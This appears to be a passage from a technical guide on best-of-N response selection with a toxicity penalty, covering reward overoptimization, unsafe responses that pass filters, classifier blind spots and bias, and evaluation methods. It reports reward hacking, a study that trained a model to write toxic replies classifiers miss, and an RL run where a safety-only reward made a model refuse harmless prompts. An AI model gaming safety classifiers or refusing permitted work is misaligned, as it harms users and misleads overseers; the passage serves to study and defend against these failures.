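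Human raters can skip many prompts when comparing two values of λ, because the selector often returns the same response for both. In the three-prompt sweep, moving from λ = 5 to λ = 20 changes only the response to the hostile prompt, so raters need to compare only G and H. They should rate helpfulness and harm separately, without seeing which λ produced which response. Separate ratings let the operator see whether a higher weight reduced harm or just made the responses less useful.

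Testing with more prompts can rule out rarer failures. If a fraction p of replies are toxic, the chance of seeing none in n independent replies is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the highest toxicity rate consistent with seeing no toxic replies at 95% confidence. If 3,000 prompts produce no toxic replies, the true rate is therefore probably below 0.1%. The limit is 0.3% for 1,024 prompts, the number in the Llama comparison above, and 1.2% for 256.

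A rate of 0.1% could still mean 1,000 toxic replies a day for a service that sends a million. Finding three toxic replies in 3,000 would raise the upper limit on the rate to 0.26%. Comparing two weights takes even larger samples. An operator would need about 23,500 replies at each weight to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.2% to 0.1%, using the usual 5% significance level and separate prompts for each weight.

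These figures assume that the evaluator catches every toxic reply. If it misses one in five, the limit from 3,000 clean replies rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. They also assume that the test prompts are independent and similar to real traffic, so 300 replies to each of ten prompts don't count as 3,000. A clean result on ordinary traffic also reveals little about unusual prompts. If 1% of the prompts are hostile, a test of 3,000 contains only about 30 of them, and 30 clean replies are consistent with a toxic rate of up to 9.5% on hostile prompts. The operator needs a separate sample of hostile prompts, large enough to set a limit on the toxic rate for them.

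## How selection magnifies scoring errors as the pool grows

A larger candidate pool contains more good responses, but also more that a scoring model has overrated. This leads to the winner's curse, a term from economics. When companies bid for something of uncertain value, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it and so pays too much. Khalaf and colleagues point out that best-of-N has the same weakness, because the highest score in a pool is likely to be partly error.

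### How errors enter the composite score

Suppose every candidate has a true quality and a true toxicity, and the two scoring models measure each with some error. The composite score is then

S = (true quality − λ × true toxicity) + (quality error − λ × toxicity error)

The selector returns the candidate with the highest total, whichever bracket the points come from. A toxicity score that is too low raises S, because S subtracts weighted toxicity. If the classifier gives 0.1 to a response with a true toxicity of 0.9, the error of −0.8 adds 1.6 points at λ = 2 and 8 points at λ = 10. By comparison, only 6 points of quality separate the most helpful response from the refusal in the four-candidate example.

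A high λ therefore makes the classifier's mistakes the main source of error in the combined score. If quality errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, toxicity errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two are independent, the variance of the combined error is 1 + 0.01λ². The classifier accounts for 4% of that variance at λ = 2, 50% at λ = 10 and 96% at λ = 50. Since λ also multiplies real differences in toxicity, a high value does little damage when those differences are much larger than the classifier's errors. But when all the candidates are about equally harmless, their ranking at a high λ mostly reflects the classifier's errors.

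### A case with normal errors

The calculation is simplest when the true composite score and the error are independent and each normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The measured score is their sum, so it has a standard deviation of √2. On average, the highest of 16 normal draws is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 256 is 2.83. The winner's measured score therefore averages about 2.5 at N = 16 and 4.0 at N = 256. Half of this is error, because the true score and the error vary equally. The winner's average error rises from about 1.2 to 2.0, as does its average true score.

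The winner's measured score is twice its true score, but the larger pool still gives a better response. Even with noisier scores, where the error's standard deviation is 2, the winner's true score rises from about 0.8 to 1.3 as the pool grows. Independent normal errors remove much of the gain from a larger pool, but they don't make the chosen response worse than one from a smaller pool.

The chosen response's true score declines as the pool grows only if scoring errors have more extreme values than a normal distribution produces, or mainly favour bad responses. Toxicity classifiers make the second kind of error. Their scores can't go below 0, so only a toxic response can get a score far below its true toxicity and benefit from a large error.

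Toxicity can also rise with N when both scores are perfect, because in many pools the more helpful responses are also more toxic. If true quality and toxicity are normally distributed with a correlation of ρ and standard deviations of σ_q and σ_t, selection lowers average toxicity only when λ is greater than ρσ_q/σ_t. If ρ is 0.5, σ_q is 1 point and σ_t is 0.2, that threshold is 2.5. Below the threshold, a larger pool gives a more toxic winner on average, and raising λ corrects this.

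### Measurements of the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as selection becomes stronger. Human labels for such a large experiment would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They selected responses by proxy score and checked the winners with the large "gold" model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-N it followed the formula

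gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence given earlier, and α and β are constants for each proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it at N up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold scores well.

Under the formula, the gain over the base model peaks at d = α/2β and then declines slowly, because d grows very slowly with N. If the peak is at d = 1.5, or about 25 candidates, the selector loses about 11% of its peak gain by 150 candidates and all of it by about 22,000. These are averages, however, and a small decline in average quality could come from a few very bad responses.

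Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Selection helped a 6-billion-parameter base model less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A stronger base model therefore may not make a larger pool safe.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found similar limits in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula, which also includes the amount of preference data, explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. A gold model only stands in for people, but the decline also appears when answers can be checked. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N accuracy rose and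 then fell as N grew.

Khalaf and colleagues explain when true reward falls. As N grows, the winner comes from an ever smaller group at the top of the proxy ranking, so the result depends on how good those responses really are. In one experiment, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy correct except near the top, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. With 50 candidates, the winner comes from the top 5% of responses 92% of the time. Even when the proxy was wrong only in this top 5%, a less strict form of selection gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N at around that pool size.

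They also present a theorem that true reward can change direction at most once as N grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. As stated, the theorem covers any bounded true reward, but this is too broad. Let u be the fraction of responses with a proxy score no higher than a given response's, and suppose that response's true reward is u − u¹⁰ + 0.5u¹⁰⁰. The winner's average true reward is then

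N/(N + 1) − N/(N + 10) + 0.5N/(N + 100)

This is 0.41 at N = 1, 0.53 at N = 3, 0.33 at N = 30 and 0.46 at N = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold if true reward rises to a single peak along the proxy ranking and then falls. An operator can't be sure of that in advance, so they should test the whole range of pool sizes they might use.

### When unsafe responses pass a filter

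Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a selector that returns the highest-reward response among those that pass a hard filter. They define safety hacking as returning an unsafe response that passed the filter. If no response passes, the selector returns nothing, which doesn't count as safety hacking.

The risk depends on how many unsafe responses pass the filter and how highly the reward model scores them. Even a very accurate filter can fail almost every time if the pool is large enough. Suppose 1% of the base model's responses are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe response. The selector returns one of them whenever the pool contains one, which happens 63% of the time at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500. If only 0.1% of responses are like this, the chance reaches 95% at about N = 3,000.

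In a large pool, the outcome depends on the highest rewards, called the upper tail of the distribution. The chance of safety hacking approaches 1 as the pool grows if there is a rising reward cut-off above which the expected number of safe passing candidates shrinks to zero and the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. With normally distributed reward errors, this happens whenever the errors vary more for unsafe passing responses than for safe ones, even if the safe ones are much better on average.

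Wachi and colleagues show the effect in a simulation where 39% of candidates are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter rejects the other 60%. Among the responses that pass, safe ones have a true reward of 0.8 and a reward error with a standard deviation of 0.2, while unsafe ones have a true reward of 0.2 and an error standard deviation of 1.0. As the pool size N grew from 1 to 8,192, the share of unsafe selections rose from 0.023 to 0.9996, and average true reward fell from about 0.79 to 0.20. When both groups had the same error standard deviation of 0.2, the share of unsafe selections fell to zero by N = 32. Choosing at random among the passing responses kept that share near its original level at every N.

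They then tested real models on 714 harmful prompts from three safety benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 responses to each prompt, and a filter based on Llama Guard 3 kept those with a toxicity score of 0.05 or lower. Beaver, a reward model from the Safe RLHF project, ranked the remaining responses. A separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark then classified the top-ranked responses as safe or unsafe. The researchers repeated the test with Skywork, another reward model, using the same responses, filter and safety labels.

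| Share of returned responses | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe at N = 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Unsafe at N = 256 | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| At N = 256: only unsafe candidates passed | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| At N = 256: an unsafe candidate outscored the safe ones | 11.7% | 5.3% |

The last two rows add up to the row above them, apart from rounding. At N = 1, every unsafe result is a case where only an unsafe candidate passed. With 256 candidates this is rare, because almost every pool contains a safe response that passes. Most of the remaining unsafe results occur when the reward model scores an unsafe response above the safe ones. This happened more than twice as often with Beaver as with Skywork.

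One possible reason is that Beaver learned from judgements of helpfulness alone, and a reply that carries out a harmful request may look more helpful than one that refuses. Wachi and colleagues didn't test this explanation. It matters here because a selector with a separate toxicity score will often use a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

With ShieldGemma as the filter and Beaver as the reward model, unsafe selections rose less, from 12.1% to 14.8%. When both safe and unsafe responses passed at N = 256, an unsafe one won 35% of the time. The main weakness of these tests is that another model, HarmBench, supplied the safety labels, so some "unsafe" winners may be harmless responses it misjudged. In the main Beaver test, GPT-5 mini's ratings of safe usefulness fell as N grew, which supports the finding. All the prompts were harmful, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary traffic.

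### What carries over to subtraction

Wachi and colleagues tested a hard filter, so their percentages don't measure how q − λt would perform. But q − λt has the same main problem, because a toxic response that the classifier misses gets almost no penalty. Suppose the best safe candidate has a quality of 6.0 and a toxicity score of 0.02, and a toxic one that the classifier missed has a quality of 7.0 and a toxicity score of 0.04. At λ = 10 the composite scores are 5.8 and 6.6, so the toxic response wins. The safe one wins only when λ is above 50. If the toxic response had a toxicity score of 0.01, no λ would make the safe one win.

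Subtraction can also return a response that the classifier correctly identified as toxic, if its quality score is high enough. When λ is very high, subtraction favours the responses with the lowest toxicity scores in the pool, some of which are low only because of error. Using logits increases this second risk because they exaggerate differences between scores near 0. A filter doesn't favour the lowest scores, because it treats all scores under its limit alike.

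A robotics study gives direct evidence that selecting by a weighted sum magnifies scoring errors as the pool grows. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose movements for a simulated robot arm by adding a safety score and a task score with equal weights. A second simulation predicted what each movement would do, and the researchers added errors to its predictions. As the pool grew, the selector chose more unsafe movements because the predictions had missed the danger. The number of these movements rose from 17 to 50 with one kind of error and from 16 to 42 with another.

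With a third kind of error, they used a hard filter, and such choices rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. The filter couldn't have prevented the failures under the weighted sum either. A movement with no predicted violation has no penalty, so if it wins under the weighted sum, it has the highest task score among the movements that look safe, and the filter would choose it too.

Selection still helped on average. Across 60 tasks, going from 1 candidate to 75 reduced the share of attempts with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1% with faulty predictions and to 4.5% with accurate ones. The errors eliminated about four-fifths of the possible improvement. In one group of tasks, which the researchers highlighted because the effect was strong, the violation rate rose from 10% at N = 30 to 18% at N = 75. An average over all prompts can hide such an increase, so an operator should also check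 results by type of prompt.

### Capping the pool

The simplest protection is to limit the pool size, N. Suppose 0.1% of the base model's responses to a prompt are toxic ones that the classifier misses. The selector can return such a response only if the pool contains one, and the chance of that is 1.6% at N = 16 and 23% at N = 256. These are upper bounds on the chance of returning a missed toxic response for any reward model and any λ. However, a small pool may contain no acceptable response to a difficult prompt.

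Researchers disagree about whether a well-chosen cap is enough. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) judge a selector by its average true reward and a reward model by its mean squared error on the base model's responses. By these measures, they find that best-of-N falls short of the best possible result even with a well-chosen N. In the worst cases they construct, the loss grows at least in proportion to the reward error times √N, so quadrupling the number of candidates doubles this lower bound. They propose penalising the selector for making a few responses much more likely than under the base model.

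Sriraman and Block reply that reward models learn from comparisons, so the natural measure is how often people prefer the selected response to an ordinary one. They judge the reward model by its errors in ranking pairs, which, unlike squared error, don't change when all the rewards are doubled. Under these two measures, they show that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They also show that the method of Huang and colleagues can do much worse than a simpler alternative.

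The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Both papers find that best-of-N performs poorly when N is too large, and consider it optimal with a well-chosen N when responses are either right or wrong. For a safety selector, average true reward seems the better measure because it accounts for severity. If 99 responses are each 0.1 points better than the alternative and one is 50 points worse, the selector wins 99% of comparisons but loses about 0.4 points on average. However, both analyses use a single reward, with no separate toxicity score.

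Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from the best-scoring part of the pool instead. With 64 candidates, for example, the program could pick one of the top four at random. No response then becomes more than 16 times as likely as it was under the base model, which is the same limit as for best-of-16. They prove that a larger pool doesn't weaken this method's guarantee, but the operator still has to decide how large the top group should be. They expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice when N doesn't have to vary.

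### Softer selection

Soft best-of-N applies the tilted distribution to a pool of responses that have already been generated. It picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(κS), where κ corresponds to 1/γ, so it doesn't always return an overrated response that has the top score. As κ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

When the scores are correct, soft selection does worse than ordinary best-of-N because it sometimes returns a lower-scoring candidate. In the four-candidate example at λ = 5, A and B both have composite scores of 5.0, C has 5.55 and D has 1.95. Ordinary best-of-N always returns C. At κ = 1, soft selection returns C 46% of the time and A, the most toxic candidate, 26% of the time. At κ = 5, these figures are 89% and 6%. An operator could first remove candidates over a toxicity limit and then apply soft selection to the rest, which would at least exclude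 the toxic responses that the classifier detects.

Khattar and colleagues tested soft selection with 75 candidates. With the best κ for each kind of error, violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2%, from 9.5% to 7.2%, and from 9.8% to 8.2%. But the best κ was different for each kind of error. Very soft selection lost most of the benefit because it made too little use of the scores.

HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, uses a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores to choose N or κ. For soft selection, it converts the proxy scores to percentile ranks and raises κ while higher-ranked responses among those selected also have higher true scores, on average. It stops when the covariance between rank and true score is zero. In a test with gold-model scores for 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, the tuned settings reached the peak gold-model score and avoided the decline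 after it. When the proxy consistently disagreed with the gold model, it was best not to select at all.

True scores are hard to get. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger reward model or a language-model judge, but then HedgeTune tunes the selector to that model's errors. For a composite score, the sample also needs reliable toxicity measurements and enough of the rare toxic responses that the classifier misses. HedgeTune looks for a single turning point in average true reward, so it can miss a second one, and because it relies on an average, it can accept a setting that occasionally does serious harm.

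Pessimistic sampling limits the influence of any high score. Wachi and colleagues adapt the method of Huang and colleagues to a pool that has already passed a filter. The program first limits extreme rewards to a fixed range. It then finds a threshold and chooses each response with a probability proportional to how far its reward exceeds that threshold. If three responses have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and the threshold is 1, the program returns the first response with probability 2/3, the second with probability 1/3, and never returns the third. A strength setting determines the threshold, and a stronger setting spreads the choice over more responses.

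The chance of returning an unsafe response then has an upper limit that doesn't depend on N. If κ₀ is the share of passing responses that are unsafe, R is the range of rewards after the cut-off and β is the strength, the limit is

κ₀ + √((R/β) × κ₀(1 − κ₀))

This guarantee is weak: with 1% of passing responses unsafe and R/β = 4, it allows unsafe selections up to 21% of the time. Actual results can be much better. In the simulation described above, only 1.5% of selections were unsafe at N = 8,192. With Beaver, the unsafe rate for pessimistic sampling also stayed closer than that for best-of-N to the rate for random choice among passing responses. But with Skywork, pessimistic sampling returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time at N = 256, compared with 6.8% for best-of-N. Skywork's highest scores usually went to safe responses, so reducing the influence of those scores raised the unsafe rate.

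*From Curiosity to Caution* uses another pessimistic method, whose accuracy on GSM8K kept improving as N grew. That is encouraging for mathematics, but it doesn't show that the method would detect a harmful reply.

### A better reward model

Switching the reward model from Beaver to Skywork cut unsafe selections at N = 256 by about half in Wachi and colleagues' experiments, with no change to the filter. Average accuracy isn't enough to identify such a reward model, because selection depends on how it ranks the highest-scoring responses. An operator can test this ranking on stored pools by taking the responses that the classifier labels harmless, having people check the highest-scoring ones for safety, and counting how often an unsafe response outranks the best safe one. A good result applies only to the pool sizes tested, since unsafe responses may still score highest in a larger pool.

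Changing the weights can help if one score is less reliable than the other. Khattar and colleagues refitted their two weights for each kind of error and used them with soft selection. In the group of tasks where violations had risen to 18%, soft selection completed 86% of attempts safely with the new weights, compared with 68% with the original ones. For another kind of error, refitting reduced safe completion and increased violations.

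### Plotting held-out toxicity against N

An operator can check whether larger pools do harm by plotting the toxicity of the selected responses against N. As in the test of λ, a held-out evaluator has to measure this toxicity. The operator generates one large pool for each test prompt, say 256 candidates, and runs the selector on the first 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256, keeping λ and the scoring models fixed. The graph should show the held-out toxicity, the classifier's own toxicity scores and a held-out measure of quality.

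| Classifier's toxicity scores | Held-out toxicity | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Falls | Larger pools are making responses safer |
| Fall or stay low | Rises | The selector is returning toxic responses that the classifier misses |
| Rise | Rises | λ is too low for the quality differences in the pool |

This takes far fewer labels than labeling every response. When a pool doubles in size, the new half contains the winner about half the time, so the nine pool sizes from 1 to 256 have only five different winners per prompt on average. For the 714 prompts in Wachi and colleagues' study, that would mean labeling about 3,600 responses instead of 182,784. With so few labels, the curve depends partly on the order in which the candidates arrived. Wachi and colleagues averaged over 100 random orders, which gives a smoother curve but requires labels for more responses.

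The operator should choose N on one set of prompts and confirm it on another. If held-out toxicity starts to rise at N = 64, a cap of 32 is a reasonable choice, unless it makes responses to difficult prompts much less useful. The graph should also have a separate line for harmful prompts.

For each toxic winner, the operator can then have the held-out evaluator check the rest of the pool. If the pool had no safe response, the program needs more candidates or a fixed reply. If a safe response was in the pool but lost, more candidates may make the problem worse, and the operator should try a smaller pool or another reward model.

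## What the toxicity classifier gets wrong and how it is gamed

A harmful response may win if the toxicity classifier misses the harm (a false negative). If the classifier flags a good response by mistake, that response loses points, and a refusal or even a more toxic reply may win instead. Reading the winning responses reveals missed harm but not the good answers that lost, so an operator needs different checks for the two errors.

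### Harmful answers in polite language

A classifier trained on rude comments can fail to flag politely worded instructions for a crime. *Llama Guard* reports results for several tools on responses that break Meta's own safety policy. The table shows the share of these responses that each tool flagged at a cut-off of 0.5.

| Type of harm | Perspective | OpenAI's moderation service | Llama Guard |
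|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 49% | 56% | 76% |
| Criminal planning | 17% | 28% | 88% |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 7% | 11% | 78% |
| Drugs and other controlled substances | 2% | 2% | 88% |
| All types, including two not listed | 25% | 33% | 87% |

Perspective caught about half of the violent and hateful responses and almost none of those about drugs. These figures date from 2023, and the comparison again favors Llama Guard because it uses Llama Guard's own policy. Perspective caught few responses about weapons or drugs because Jigsaw didn't build it to detect them, and it has no category for either. But a selector that relies on Perspective will pass answers on these topics, and raising the toxicity weight λ won't help much.

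Guard models catch more of this harm but can raise more false alarms. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), a study of harmful text in web data, compares Perspective with Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI's moderation test set. Both had an F1 of 0.66, but their errors differed. Perspective caught 55% of the harmful texts, and 82% of the texts it flagged were harmful. Llama Guard 3 caught 81%, but only 56% of the texts it flagged were harmful. Giving Llama Guard 3 a description of each category and two examples raised the share of correct flags to 64% and lowered the share of harmful texts caught to 78%.

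A low F1 can also mean that the cut-off is wrong. On the test set of *AEGIS* (2024), a paper on moderation models, Perspective had an F1 of only 0.24 but an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.86. That area measures how well a tool ranks unsafe texts above safe ones across all cut-offs, so Perspective may have ranked many texts correctly while scoring the unsafe ones below the cut-off. A hard filter would pass those texts, but subtracting weighted toxicity could still use the small differences in their scores. The 0.86 may overstate how well Perspective ranks texts, because even a random ranking gets a high figure if most of the texts are unsafe.

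Newer guards also differ widely. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the average F1 on seven sets of English responses was 62.2 out of 100 for the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, 70.7 for Llama Guard 3, 67.5 for the newer Llama Guard 4 and 83.9 for the largest Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard's average uses the better of its strict and loose modes on each set, but strict mode alone gives 83.6. On one set, from the Safe RLHF project, Llama Guard 3 scored 45.2 and the largest Qwen3Guard 70.5. The Qwen team ran these tests itself, so an operator should repeat the comparison on responses from the application.

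To find harmful responses that are politely worded, the operator can collect the selected responses to prompts about drugs, weapons and crime, and score each one, with its prompt, using a guard model that wasn't used in the selection. People should then read the responses that the selector's toxicity classifier scored near 0 and the guard model scored near 1.

### False alarms on dialect, identity and counter-speech

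Jigsaw found in its own early tests that Perspective scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because they named an identity. In their review of research on Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues list later findings that it also disproportionately flagged African-American English, reclaimed slurs (insults that the targeted group has adopted for itself) and content about LGBTQIA+ people. Sap and colleagues documented the bias against African-American English in academic classifiers in 2019, so it isn't limited to Perspective.

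*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) analysed five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they still often relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too much content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and too much counter-speech (speech that challenges a hateful message). All five also missed hate expressed in coded language. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

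In the four-candidate example, C is the useful, harmless answer, with a quality of 5.8 and a toxicity score of 0.05. Suppose the user asked about the history of a slur, C quotes the word, and the classifier wrongly raises C's toxicity score by 0.3. At λ = 10, C's composite score falls from 5.3 to 2.3, and B wins with 3.5. If B's toxicity score of 0.30 reflects real rudeness, the error gives the user a more toxic reply. The error also lets D, the refusal, win at any λ above about 15.5, instead of only above 95.

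A false alarm that raises every candidate's toxicity score equally does no harm under subtraction. If all four candidates contain the flagged word and each score rises by 0.3, their ranking stays the same, whereas a hard filter with a limit of 0.30 would reject them all. Subtraction goes wrong when only some candidates contain the dialect, identity term or quotation that triggers the false alarm, because it then favours the candidates that avoid the subject.

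A filter with a generous limit, however, ignores mild false alarms that subtraction would penalise. In an experiment in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), language models wrote replies to 128 toxic messages. Perspective scored replies from the models without extra training at up to 0.43, though some of these scores may reflect real rudeness. A limit of 0.5 would pass all of these replies. Subtraction at λ = 10 would take up to 4.3 points from a reply, more than the 3.8-point quality gap between C and the refusal. The limit would still have caught some replies from models fine-tuned on Reddit conversations, which sometimes scored above 0.5.

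Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms can make the classifier miss most toxic comments. *Watch Your Language* (2023) reports that, at high thresholds, 96% of the comments that Perspective's severe-toxicity score flagged were toxic, but it flagged only 2% of the toxic comments.

The classifier's scores also depend on the language of the response. Hartmann and colleagues' review cites a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. At λ = 10, the penalty is 1.0 points for the Hindi insult and 9.7 for the English one. If some candidates are in Hindi and others in English, the selector will tend to choose the Hindi insult over the English one. German text got higher scores than comparable text in other languages. An operator therefore needs to check the classifier in each language and may need a different λ for each.

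Bias can also affect the base model before any selection. Google and DeepMind have reported using Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, including in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021). According to Hartmann and colleagues, such filtering removes a disproportionate amount of African-American English and LGBTQIA+ content and leaves models worse at producing the language of those communities. The candidate pool then contains fewer good answers in an affected dialect. If the operator evaluates the results with the same classifier, its scores won't show the loss.

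The operator can find false alarms by swapping identity terms in harmless stored responses and comparing the toxicity scores. At λ = 10, a difference of 0.1 offsets one point of quality. The operator can also group the prompts by subject and dialect and measure how much quality each group loses when λ goes from 0 to its chosen value. If one group loses much more than the others, and people find no more toxicity in its pools, classifier errors are probably the cause.

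### Refusals that win

A high λ favours refusals, because their toxicity scores are usually among the lowest in the pool. A reinforcement learning experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how far this can go when safety is the only goal. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, with two different rewards. The guard-only reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard rated both the model's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The mixed reward started from a helpfulness score and limited it in two cases:

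- an unsafe response could get at most −10
- a refusal could get at most −5

Any other response kept its helpfulness score. A refusal was thus better than an unsafe answer but worse than almost any safe attempt to help. The researchers tested the models on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. To keep Qwen3Guard from evaluating its own influence, they used two other models, Qwen3-235B and WildGuard, to rate safety. These are the results with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off:

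| | Before training | Guard-only reward | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, rated by Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
| Safe responses, rated by WildGuard | 64.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Refusals | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness | 9.5% | 8.5% | 10.7% |

With the guard-only reward, the model learned to refuse nearly everything. Most of the prompts were harmful, so many of these refusals were reasonable. But if the 96.6% refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the model must have refused at least about 135 of the 210 harmless ones. Its math and science scores hardly changed, so an operator who checked only those and the safety rating would have missed the problem.

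The mixed reward prevented this, but it is harder to say how safe the resulting model was. WildGuard rated 1.9% of its responses unsafe, while Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% unsafe. The two evaluators gave almost the same figures for the guard-only model, probably because refusals are easier to rate than substantive replies to harmful requests. The mixed reward's formula also appears to penalise only responses that Qwen3Guard classifies as unsafe, whereas the guard-only reward was zero for those it classifies as controversial. That may account for some of the gap. With reasoning switched on, the mixed reward also lowered the score on GPQA, a science test, from 55.9% to 51.2%.

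A selector can't push a fixed base model this far, since it can return a refusal only when the pool contains one. A reward model that gives needless refusals lower scores also counteracts the effect. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, tested best-of-64 with the Skywork reward model and no toxicity score. On harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals, selection reduced an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate from 6.0% to 0.4%. It also reduced the success rate of attacks with harmful prompts from 54.0% to 34.3%, so the reward model evidently didn't cut refusals by favouring harmful answers in general.

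Adding a toxicity penalty to reduce that third can bring the refusals back. If the reward model scores an answer 3 points above a refusal and the classifier scores the answer 0.1 higher on toxicity, the method picks the refusal at any toxicity weight λ above 30.

If an operator replaces the toxicity weight with a limit, a refusal loses its advantage over other responses that pass the limit. The operator could also use the mixed reward's rule to select responses, but would need to choose new numbers, because −5 and −10 suit one helpfulness model.

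The rule also needs a reliable way to identify refusals. On the WildGuardTest benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard found 98% of refusals, but 17% of the responses it labelled as refusals were not refusals. A selector that penalised every response with that label would lower the scores of some real answers. The label is safer for monitoring, where the operator counts how many selected responses to harmless prompts are refusals, first at λ = 0 and then at the chosen λ. A large rise means the penalty is replacing useful answers with refusals.

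### Picking errors and learning to produce them

If the base model stays fixed, a selector choosing among N responses can exploit the classifier's errors only by picking responses that the classifier happened to score wrongly, and it can make each of these at most N times as likely as before. Training the model on the selected responses removes that limit, because each round starts from a model that already produces misscored responses more often.

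In the earlier case, 0.1% of the base model's responses are toxic ones that the classifier misses. If these responses always win, a selector with 16 candidates returns one of them 1.6% of the time. If the operator then trains the model to imitate the selector's output perfectly and selects from 16 candidates again, the share rises to 23%. After a third round it is 98%. Three rounds have the same effect as a single selection from 4,096 candidates, although N is never set above 16. Real training is less exact, and missed responses don't always win, so the share would usually grow more slowly.

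Reinforcement learning can quickly exploit a crude score. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes training a guard model that explains its verdicts. When the reward depended on matching keywords, it rose close to its maximum of 1.0 within the first six training steps, although the explanations weren't truly consistent with the verdicts. Using a language model to judge the explanations gave a stricter and more informative reward. This experiment didn't involve toxicity scores, but a classifier that reacts mainly to certain words could have the same weakness.

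*Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2023) tested five classifiers on toxic replies that imply something offensive without using openly offensive words. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, for such replies, and three people labelled each one. Of the replies labelled toxic, the Perspective classifier missed 97%. The best of the five, a language model acting as a classifier, missed 58%. On an older set of toxic chatbot dialogues, those two missed 77% and 26%.

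About a fifth of the implicitly toxic replies agreed with something toxic the user had said. A classifier that is given only the reply is unlikely to detect this, because the harm lies in what the reply agrees with. A guard model that also takes the prompt as input at least has the information needed to detect it.

Wen and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to write toxic replies that classifiers miss. Averaged over five classifiers, the miss rate was 76.7% before this training. Training on the highest-ranked of five responses to each prompt raised it to 79.1%, and reinforcement learning with the same reward model raised it to 81.8%. When the reward also included one toxicity classifier's score, the rate reached 86.6%. Misses increased even for classifiers not used in training. This was an attack, so the figures don't predict how an ordinary assistant would behave, but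 they suggest that training on selected responses can also make a model's toxic replies harder to detect, though by less than reinforcement learning does.

One of their comparisons is closer to what a well-meaning operator might do. The researchers removed their own reward model and rewarded the language model for a low score from the toxicity classifier. Toxic replies fell from 54.0% to 20.9%, so the penalty worked. But the classifiers' average miss rate on the remaining toxic replies rose from 76.7% to 86.3%. Multiplying these figures gives the change an operator would see:

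| Share of all replies | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, according to people | 54.0% | 20.9% | 61% |
| Toxic and detected, averaged over the classifiers | 12.6% | 2.9% | 77% |
| Toxic and missed | 41.4% | 18.0% | 56% |

Classifier scores make the improvement look larger than it is, and most of the remaining toxicity is the kind classifiers don't detect. An operator who trains on the selector's choices should therefore have people label a new sample of responses after every round. If the classifier's average toxicity score keeps falling while people find as much toxicity as before, the model is learning to write toxic text that the classifier misses.

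### What the defences fail to catch

A second classifier used only for evaluation can find errors specific to the first. If each classifier misses 20% of toxic responses and their errors are independent, only 4% get past both. But if both learned from the same labels, they may miss almost the same 20%. Hartmann and colleagues describe an extreme case in which researchers used Perspective to label training data and then to grade the resulting models, so any mistake in the labels counted as correct in the evaluation.

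A second classifier with a different policy and different training data will share fewer of the first one's errors, but it will still share some. All five classifiers in Wen and colleagues' study missed more than half of the implicitly toxic replies from GPT-3.5. The second classifier also stops being independent if the operator repeatedly uses its results to adjust λ, N or the training data, because the final settings will then be fitted to its errors too.

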